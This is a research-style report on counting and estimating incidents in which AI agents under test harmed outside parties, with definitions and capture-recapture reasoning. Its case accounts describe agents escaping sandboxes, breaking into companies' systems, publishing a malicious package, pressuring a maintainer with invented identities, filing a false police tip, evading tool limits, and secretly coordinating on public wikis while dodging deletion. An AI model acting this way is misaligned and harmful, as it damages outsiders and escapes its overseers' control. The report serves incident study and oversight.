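# Estimating How Often AI Agent Tests Harm Outsiders

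## AI agent tests that reached outside systems, and why their number is unknown

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies that develop agents, and outside organisations that evaluate them, run many tests to train them, measure their abilities and check their safety. In July and August 2026, several of these testers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into, or tried to interfere with, the systems of people and companies not involved in the testing. Some of the cases were already months old, and nobody knows how many others there are. Researchers might be able to estimate the number using multiple-systems estimation, a statistical method that compares several incomplete lists to estimate the size of hidden populations, and which has been applied to subjects from fish stocks to war dead.

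### How agent tests work

In an agent test, the developer or evaluator sets the task, whereas in ordinary use a customer does. Each attempt at a task is called a run, and each run produces a log, or transcript, of the model's written reasoning and actions. Irregular, which builds test environments for the biggest AI developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that a typical assessment before a model's release involves thousands of simulations or more, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The company concedes that manual review of the logs is not enough at that pace.

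Testers run agents in sandboxes to keep them from affecting real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and limit what code it can run and what it can reach outside. OpenAI turns off internet access for some tasks, but at the time of the incident it still left a narrow channel through which agents could install software.

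Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag exercises. The model receives a fictional scenario in which it must break into another machine on the network and retrieve a piece of secret information, the "flag". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the challenge is open-ended and prescribes no method. If the model can reach an outsider's real system and mistakes it for the fictional target, it will attack that system while following its testers' instructions.

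Publicly released models have protections against this. Their training makes them refuse many requests, and separate programs called classifiers watch for dangerous activity and block it. Evaluators often weaken or remove these protections because they learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try, and developers want to know that before deciding how heavily to guard the released version. OpenAI (2026) ran the test behind the Hugging Face case with reduced refusals and without its production classifiers to estimate the models' maximum abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, removed classifiers and monitoring in its tests but kept the models' safety training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, also turned off the developers' classifiers in the test described in its *Incident Report*.

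Internet access involves a similar trade-off. AISI left it on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios are less realistic without it, since real attackers rely on the internet. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

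### The disclosures of summer 2026

The first public account came from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected an autonomous agent intruding into its production systems earlier that week. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events from the agent, which had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model had powered the agent or who was behind it.

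Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that the intruder was several of its own models. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped their sandbox and looked for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. An OpenAI security alert had gone off on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, so Hugging Face noticed the intrusion at least three days before OpenAI did. In a fuller account on 26 August, OpenAI reported that agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken limited private data, gained credentials to the company's messaging platform and copied some private test data into a public dataset. On 9 July an agent had also taken control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the same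 episode, and "a few accounts" during other evaluations. It named neither the services nor the evaluations.

Anthropic began searching its own logs on 23 July, in response to OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. All three incidents had happened in environments that Irregular built, the earliest in April. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In one incident, spread over four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos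 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model took and used. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

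In AISI's case, by contrast, the testers had deliberately granted internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, across seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found no resulting harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases. It reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

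On the same day, OpenAI (2026) published its account of the AISI case and disclosed another. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website during an exercise and then used credentials to operate the site. The site's domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target, and both companies had believed the exercise was offline.

Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models access to the internet, according to the statement carried in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The model had exploited a weakness in the service of an outside company, which neither Meta nor the press named. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, cited the news site The Information as reporting that the model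 was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the company's internal environment. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter of concern two days later. Irregular's spokesperson called the case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, which suggests that it was found in the same clean-up and not through a complaint from the victim.

The last of the main disclosures came on 9 September, when Anthropic reported a fourth incident. It had found the incident while compiling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in a set that its July search had missed. In January 2026, three months before the earliest of the other incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it failed to abort its task. After finding this incident, Anthropic searched far more widely, through about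 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

In September Anthropic also revised its description of the earlier cases. In July it had mentioned several hundred rows of data in the Opus 4.7 incident, but now it reported that user data had been downloaded in bulk and records deleted. In July it had judged all three incidents to be closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models were biased towards believing that the real internet was a simulation, and that they acted recklessly. Because first disclosures can change in this way, anyone who ranks incidents by severity from the early announcements will misjudge some of them.

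### Why the known cases are a minimum

Most of these incidents became known through a series of discoveries that could easily have stopped partway. Hugging Face noticed an intruder. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test and published an announcement. Anthropic read the announcement, searched, and told Irregular on 27 July what it had found. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the website, and within another week Meta had confirmed its case. Only AISI's discovery was separate from this series. OpenAI's own alert on 19 July might have led to the same discoveries even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. But no public evidence suggests that Anthropic was already about to check old logs for break-ins, and the January incident had by then gone unnoticed for half a year.

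Victims' reports would not have revealed these incidents as agent tests. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July disclosure when it published, and neither had detected anything. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but the trace this left did not lead anyone back to Anthropic. Even Hugging Face, which had good detection and published promptly, could report only that an unknown agent was responsible. If OpenAI had not made the connection, the case would now be counted as an ordinary cyberattack and left out of any list of agent tests gone wrong.

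The victims that an agent can most easily break into are probably also poorly placed to notice. Anthropic's models used basic techniques to get into systems that had weak passwords or required none. Irregular wrote that the domain in its own exercise lacked several common security practices, which is why most leading models could easily exploit it. An owner who has not set a strong password is probably not watching the logs either. Hugging Face, which has AI-assisted monitoring, is the exception among the victims.

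Testers also missed things. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp what it meant. AISI caught its case through general security monitoring because it had no live monitoring of the evaluation. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said she was surprised at how slowly the three companies had noticed what their agents were doing (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

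The list of severe incidents may, however, be close to complete for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's second search was very broad and turned up no further serious case, and a week after its first announcement, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face. These findings give no such assurance about milder incidents, such as the "few accounts" that OpenAI mentioned in passing, or about other testers. AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published, and Irregular's audit was still open when it posted later in August.

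### The missing total

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many such incidents have happened, including undetected ones. The closest figure is a rate from Irregular, which wrote that incidents "occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations". Without the number of simulations, this rate can't be converted into a total. If the company had run 100,000, the statement would allow up to nine affected runs, and if it had run a million, up to 99. Irregular did not define "advanced", and the rate can include only incidents its review had found. The company also gave no count of incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the company used words such as "several" and "a handful", and that it treated the public disclosures as one underlying issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected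 in the article that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

Public databases of AI incidents do not show how many agent tests have reached outside systems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. These cases are not limited to harm to outsiders, and METR writes that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which draws on public disclosures, warns that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence. Its contents depend on who publishes. A single independent research site supplies the largest block of records, and companies with mature disclosure programmes look worse than those that disclose nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to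 the US securities regulator, notes that the incident databases it uses rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking firms.

The number of entries in such a database is not a safe minimum either. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. It has two entries for Meta's single case, which inflates the count. According to *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model modified the other company's systems, but according to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. A third entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta into one event, which lowers the count.

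*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses the AI Incident Database, another public collection, to infer when the risk from self-driving cars moved from one phase to the next, and compares the result with reports that California requires the cars' operators to file. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison covers phases rather than totals, and self-driving cars differ from agent tests. Still, if a public database cannot track changes in a risk where good records exist, its raw counts deserve little trust where such records are missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* points to aviation and health care, where formal reporting systems collect many accidents and near misses. By contrast, the summer's disclosures depended on what each tester chose to publish and what reporters could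 find out.

### Estimating what no list contains

Multiple-systems estimation, or capture-recapture, uses the overlap between incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Suppose someone wants to know how many fish live in a pond. She catches 50, marks them and puts them back. A few days later she catches 40, and 10 of these are marked. If the second catch is a fair sample, about a quarter of the fish in the pond are marked, so the pond holds about 200. She has caught 80 different fish (50 plus 40, minus the 10 she caught twice), which leaves an estimated 120 that she hasn't seen. Lists of incidents, such as one from the testers and one from the victims, can replace the two catches, and the incidents on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

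Comparing sources this way has exposed large gaps in police crash records. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of these records, cites research from Queensland, where about two-thirds of road-crash injuries had no matching police record, and from France, where the corrected figure was 3.4 times the police count. It also cites a 1995 review by Hook and Regal for the two assumptions that fail most often, which are that the sources are independent, so that being on one list does not change the chance of being on another, and that every case is equally easy to catch.

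Both assumptions look doubtful for agent tests. Anthropic compiled its list because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two victims it reached learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. If those companies now filed their own reports, the testers' list and the victims' list would match, and the formula would give a low estimate of unseen incidents, even though the victims had not discovered the break-ins themselves. The incidents also vary widely in size, from the break-in at Hugging Face to a briefly opened account on a service that OpenAI did not name.

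Lists of incidents in which agent tests harmed outsiders might come from four sources: disclosures by AI labs, reports from victims, journalism, and the records of bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. It is unclear whether the overlap between these lists could yield a credible total. If the present records are too sparse or too dependent on one another, the remaining question is what records would suffice.

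## Deciding what to count

Before comparing any lists, researchers counting agent tests that harmed outsiders have to define what makes up one incident, how serious it must be, which activities are tests, whose tests to include and what dates to cover. The pond example didn't require this step because everybody agrees on what one fish is and where the pond ends. If one list records single actions and another records the companies affected, the overlap between them is meaningless. Setting the definitions first also keeps researchers from choosing them after seeing the results to get the total they want.

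### The unit

AISI's case can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one security incident. AISI warns against treating the 19 actions as separate incidents, since most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not fully separate either, because one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

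Anthropic's four incidents comprise seven runs, because Anthropic counts the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as one incident. The incidents affected at least six outside parties: at least two in the PyPI case (the registry and the security company), at least two in the January case, and one in each of the other two. Counting parties that were only scanned would add about 9,000 from the research model alone.

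Actions are the worst unit to count because their number depends on how finely someone divides the log. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects these cases on his blog, quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, on its search for OpenAI's agents on its sites. The foundation found that the agents had edited wikis, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries". In a count of actions, this one case would make up most of the total.

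The best candidate for the unit to count is one test affecting one outside party. Lists from testers and victims can overlap only if they use a unit that both sides can recognise. Testers can group their runs by target, and victims already know which party was affected. Individual runs are easy for a tester to count, but a victim can't see them. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that an agent was in its systems, but not how many attempts at a task the intrusion involved.

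### The threshold of harm

Most of the summer's cases were break-ins, which almost any definition would include. Milder cases are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes many of these and sorts them into four categories: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

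The best-known case is a false tip to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and perform them. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and buying things, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in the tip form that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

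The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip therefore had almost no practical effect, as Anthropic had said. The police saw no sign of a breach, but told reporters that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. They also called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

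In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to two people with knowledge of the matter who spoke to The New York Times (quoted by Willison). The department processed none of the applications, but *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the first action of a White House task force.

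A tester's own view of severity is therefore a poor threshold. In May, during a test run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model got into the protected systems of three companies. Google knew by July but disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. The company explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the system as real. Google had no incidents if the threshold is harm as judged by the tester, but three if it is unauthorised access.

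A definition works better if it rests on observable facts. A strict definition could count only cases where an agent got into a system, account or set of data that its owner had closed to it, or altered or deleted something there. A broad one could include any unauthorised effect on an outsider, such as a false statement sent to a public office or an attack that someone had to stop.

| Case | Strict | Broad |
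|---|---|---|
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | Yes | Yes |
| Claude runs commands on a university's server | Yes | Yes |
| Claude reaches data behind a token or fee | Yes | Yes |
| Agent in AISI's test offers malicious code to an open-source project | Barely | Yes |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | No | Yes |
| Claude submits visa applications | No | Yes |
| Claude uses link shorteners to get around its own tool's limits | No | No |

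The AISI case passes the strict test only because a suspicious member of the public ran the code in a secure environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. The link shortener case fails both tests because the limits Claude evaded were Anthropic's own, so the action harmed no outsiders, though it was unintended and worth reporting.

Neither definition ranks cases by how much they matter to people. The strict definition leaves out the police tip and the visa forms, which drew the strongest official reactions, but includes a property map whose data Claude accessed using tokens it found in the map's settings.

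### Which tests, and whose

A count limited to evaluations might leave out the largest case of the year. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in the result of an internal test, but the timeline it presented at a security conference in August begins with a "training run" for an unreleased model. Willison first wondered whether the company meant an evaluation, then noticed that it also mentioned a reward signal, which is used in training. He says another group of OpenAI's agents, which spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis, were also models in training. Victims can't tell training from evaluation, so a count that relies on their reports has to include both.

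Internal use is different because a developer's employees who use an agent for their own work are doing what customers do. Anyone who counted internal use would need a reason to leave customers out. Excluding it requires extra sorting, because Anthropic's October report covers internal use together with evaluations.

The count also depends on which organisations it covers. A count of AI companies' own tests would omit AISI's case, although it involved models from two of those companies. A count that assigned incidents to everyone involved would count Irregular's cases twice, once for Irregular and once for its client. Covering only the organisations that have disclosed incidents would also be a mistake, because the unseen incidents may well have happened at the others. It is safer to include any organisation that develops general-purpose models or tests them with the developer's permission.

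### Counts and rates

A count is the number of incidents, and a rate divides that number, or the number of affected runs, by the amount of testing (the denominator). The two can rank testers in opposite orders. In July, Anthropic found 6 affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 4 per 100,000. AISI found 10 in 122, or 8 per cent. Anthropic had three incidents and AISI had one, but Anthropic's rate of affected runs was about 1,900 times lower.

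Part of this gap arises because Anthropic counted runs in which the agent broke into something, while AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action. If we count only the AISI run in which the agent briefly reached a stranger's secure environment, AISI's rate drops to 1 in 122, or 0.8 per cent, which is still nearly 200 times Anthropic's.

Differences between the models explain some of the rest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. But in the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, Mythos 5 accounted for only one of the six affected runs. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing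 to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time.

The conditions of a test matter a great deal. Every agent in AISI's exercise had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained access. AISI's task was also hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, though it adds that some agents did so even with the correct instructions. Length may matter too. Anthropic's seven affected runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gives an agent far more time to cause harm than a run of a few minutes. When tests differ this much in length, hours would be a better denominator than runs.

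The rate also depends on which runs are included. AISI's 122 runs all come from one exercise, which it reviewed because something had already gone wrong. The institute uses tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, and including those would probably lower the rate. Anthropic's figures show how large this effect can be. Its September search covered 481 million transcripts, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. Dividing the seven affected runs by 9.2 million gives about 76 per 100 million, while dividing them by 481 million gives about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is lower than July's by a factor of almost 3,000, even though Anthropic had found one more incident.

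Multiple-systems estimation produces a count. Turning it into a rate takes a denominator from every tester the count covers, and few have published one.

### Dates and delays

The pond method assumes a closed population, in which no fish arrive or leave between the two catches. If young fish hatch in the meantime, the marked ones make up a smaller share of the second catch and the estimate is too high. Incident lists that cover different months cause the same error, even though past incidents can't leave the population.

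Suppose 10 incidents happen every month from January to August, for a total of 80. A log review covers January to June and finds half of those 60 incidents, or 30. Victims begin reporting in May and report half of the 40 incidents from May to August, or 20. Only the 20 incidents in May and June could appear on both lists, and if the lists are independent, about a quarter of them will, or 5. The pond formula then gives 30 × 20 ÷ 5 = 120, which is 50% more than the actual total of 80.

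Slow discovery creates such mismatches even when two lists nominally cover the same period. AISI noticed its case within three days of the first unsanctioned action. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip, discovering it on 28 September according to Bot Mutiny. It then took at least nine more days to tell the police. (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) dates the notice to 7 October; Anthropic dates it to 8 October.) The January break-in took about seven months to find. A list compiled in September would have had a fair chance of including an incident from January, but much less chance of including one from August. If every list misses many incidents from the latest months, the estimate will instead be too low.

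Researchers can reduce both errors by dating each incident by when it happened, using the same period for every list, and leaving some months between the end of the period and the day they close the lists. They can't eliminate the errors, because a three-month wait would have missed the January case, and a much longer one would produce an estimate for models that nobody uses any more.

### The OECD's definitions

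*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) offers ready-made definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

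The break-in at Hugging Face is an incident under this definition. AISI's case looks like a hazard because the institute found no resulting harm. The police tip also looks like a hazard. But the hazard category also includes events that never reached an outsider. Anthropic found several misconfigured sandboxes that its models had used without compromising anything beyond them. A run that merely had internet access by mistake might also qualify, and there could be many thousands of those. Victims could never report such hazards, so a list of them would not overlap with any list of victims' reports.

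The OECD also allows an incident to be a "series of events" but doesn't say where a series ends, so it is unclear what counts as one incident. Its definitions work for a monitor that sorts news reports, but an estimate needs a line between the two categories, drawn where a test first affects an outsider.

### A working definition

An incident is one or more runs of the same agent test that have an unauthorised effect on the same outside party. The test may be an evaluation or a training run, by any organisation that develops general-purpose models or tests them with the developer's permission. An effect is unauthorised if the agent enters, changes or uses something in a way that its owner has forbidden or plainly does not offer. An attack also counts if a person or a security system had to stop it. A run that affects several parties counts once, under the party it affected most seriously.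 The count covers incidents that occurred from 1 January to 31 August 2026, and the lists close at the end of November. Researchers should also mark which incidents meet the strict threshold, so that they can estimate both totals.

The 20 visa applications all went to one department, so they count as one incident if they came from the same test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, so there may have been two tests and therefore two incidents. Neither incident would meet the strict threshold.

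The malicious code in AISI's test counts even though the maintainer refused it, because the refusal is what stopped the attack. AISI's case as a whole could count as one to ten incidents, depending on how many of its ten affected runs reached the same people. A cautious count would treat it as one.

In the last case, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for a statistics project. The model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The incident meets even the strict threshold, but it does not count because the researcher was using the model for work, not testing it.

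## What each source of reports catches and misses

An incident that fits this definition can become public in four ways. The tester may announce it, the victim may report it, someone may file it with a bug bounty programme, or a journalist or independent researcher may publish it. Each route favours some incidents over others, and disclosure by one route often leads to disclosure by another. The estimated total will be too low if being on one list makes an incident more likely to be on a second (positive dependence), and too high if it makes it less likely (negative dependence).

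### Disclosures by testers

A tester can announce an incident only if it kept the log, searched it, understood what the agent did and decided to publish. In most of the cases described so far, testers announced late because they searched late or misread what they found. Google's three incidents stayed private because Google decided not to publish them.

In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular's spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the three break-ins only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said it had not disclosed them because "the model acted appropriately". *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that Gemini reportedly took no information from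 the companies.

Anthropic treated very similar behaviour differently. Its unreleased research model, like Gemini, stopped once it recognised a real system, but Anthropic published the case in July. Whether a break-in of this kind is disclosed therefore depends on the company's policy as well as on what happened. The incidents most likely to be missing are those that a tester considers harmless or in which it thinks the model behaved well.

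The testers' announcements also have a common origin. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same issue, which the four companies disclosed separately over seven weeks. It isn't clear that Google found its own cases. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026), an AFP report, says Google discovered them in July, while The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) says somebody disclosed them to Google at the end of that month. Either way, the labs' announcements make up a single list for an estimate. They can't be compared as separate lists because each lab reports on its own models, so Google's list and Anthropic's would have no entries in common however many incidents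 there were.

A tester can know of many more incidents than it announces. By early October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its July and August announcements had mentioned around ten affected parties, on a generous count. Some of the later notices may concern cases too mild to count, but nobody can sort the cases by severity or match them against other lists with only a total.

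OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search behind those notices, in which its models went through about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 dedicated processors. A start-up or a small evaluator can't pay for a search on that scale, so an incident at a small tester is less likely to be found, even if the tester is willing to publish.

### Reports from victims

The best-documented victim is Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the agency's portal for Medicare statistics. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the following timeline from them.

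| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff come across the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
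| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| 24 September | The breach is public, after a statement by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese | 97 |

The last date comes from *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written. Yet the agency has a security operations centre that works around the clock.

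Services Australia can now describe the breach in some detail, but like the companies that Anthropic notified, it found out only because the tester knew. The case is therefore not a real overlap between the two lists.

Victims of ordinary break-ins also often learn of them from outsiders. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that this was true of 57 per cent of the organisations whose intrusions it investigated in 2024. Victims of agent tests are probably less likely to find out. The figure excludes intrusions that nobody discovered, and some of the outside notice came from attackers' ransom notes, which an agent looking for the answer to a test question has no reason to send.

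Other victims notice something and just clean it up. In May and June, OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki, an old German-language programming wiki, with messages to one another. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by 19 June an agent had noticed that the administrator was deleting its pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman that the wiki's operator spent hours on the clean-up, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Leitner preferred not to say whether he had been in touch with the authorities. If he had, the case would be on a list of victims that no outsider can see.

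Many site owners probably never checked their sites. Those in the Reuters report include a Massachusetts teacher who set up a chemistry wiki in 2008 and two Polish tech workers with personal websites, none of whom answered the reporters' messages. DseWiki had received 20 edits in the previous ten years. A victims' list will therefore lean towards organisations with staff who watch their systems, and towards effects that are hard to overlook. It will also miss victims who know but keep quiet. Google says it made sure that the three companies whose systems Gemini entered were aware, but it hasn't named them.

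### Bug bounties and security reports

Bug bounty records describe flaws in a company's own products, not incidents in which those flaws were exploited. Someone might report that anyone can read a certain database without logging in. That person doesn't have to say whether anyone has already read it, or whether an agent in a test did.

The AI companies' own reporting programmes have only partly covered harm by agents. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded reports about the content of its models' responses. Google's programme for AI flaws, which opened in October 2025, pays for reports of "rogue actions", but Google uses the term for attacks in which an outsider gets one of its AI products to change a user's account or data. Both sets of rules were about products that a researcher can open and try, whereas a model in a test often hasn't been released. An outsider encounters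 such a model only if it turns up in their system, and then usually can't tell which company to contact.

Confidentiality terms make these records even harder to use. OpenAI's 2023 rules required researchers to keep the details of a flaw confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. Such terms are reasonable because they give a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. But they also mean that only the company has the full list, and that a researcher who came across an agent's intrusion might not be free to tell a reporter or the victim.

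None of the incidents described here first became public through a bounty report. The closest cases are two in which the testers themselves reported flaws through ordinary channels. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". After the Hugging Face break-in, the software company JFrog published a list of fixes to a product that OpenAI had used in its test environment. Willison noted that the list credited OpenAI staff with reporting eight of the flaws. A researcher who treated the agency's inbox or JFrog's list as an independent source would count OpenAI's own reports twice.

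Bounty records might still be somewhat useful if bounty hunters and agents tended to find the same flaws independently. Two studies from 2017 measured how often human researchers did so. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that someone else found about 5.7 per cent of them within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that someone else found 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of flaws, since people had reported those in the second study to the software's makers.

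Even at the higher rate, at least four in five flaws had only one finder in that time. Such a small overlap would leave the estimate very uncertain. Capable agents may have raised the rate since 2017, because copies of one model with similar tasks are likely to try the same things first. But two reports of the same flaw don't necessarily describe the same incident. If a researcher reports an open database in March and an agent enters it in May, both have found the same weakness, but only the agent's entry belongs in the count.

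### Journalists and independent researchers

Reporters have found incidents mainly through people who already knew about them. The news site The Information broke the story of Meta's model, and Willison presumes that the Wall Street Journal had a tip about Google's. Because tips come from insiders, they can reveal incidents that a tester found and kept to itself, but not ones that the tester overlooked. Reporters also have little reason to look for incidents that a company has already announced, so the incidents they find themselves are less likely to overlap with the announced ones.

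Independent researchers don't need a source inside the company if an agent has left traces in public. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors published their report on DseWiki, with about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were allowed to read the web but not write to it during a timed task, but they had found a way to post answers for one another. The researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing, but either would count under the definition above.

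OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki since June. According to the timeline on collusion.wiki, visitors from OpenAI-related internet addresses arrived on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped the next day. Neither OpenAI nor METR explicitly mentioned the wiki in their final reports of 26 August on the Hugging Face case. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked inside OpenAI with two METR staff members for a total of six days. Redwood explains that their review focused on 7 to 13 July and that earlier incidents were out of scope. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) blames OpenAI for keeping the wiki out of that review and argues that companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. A review inside a company adds little to the testers' list of incidents if it covers only an incident that everyone already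 knows about.

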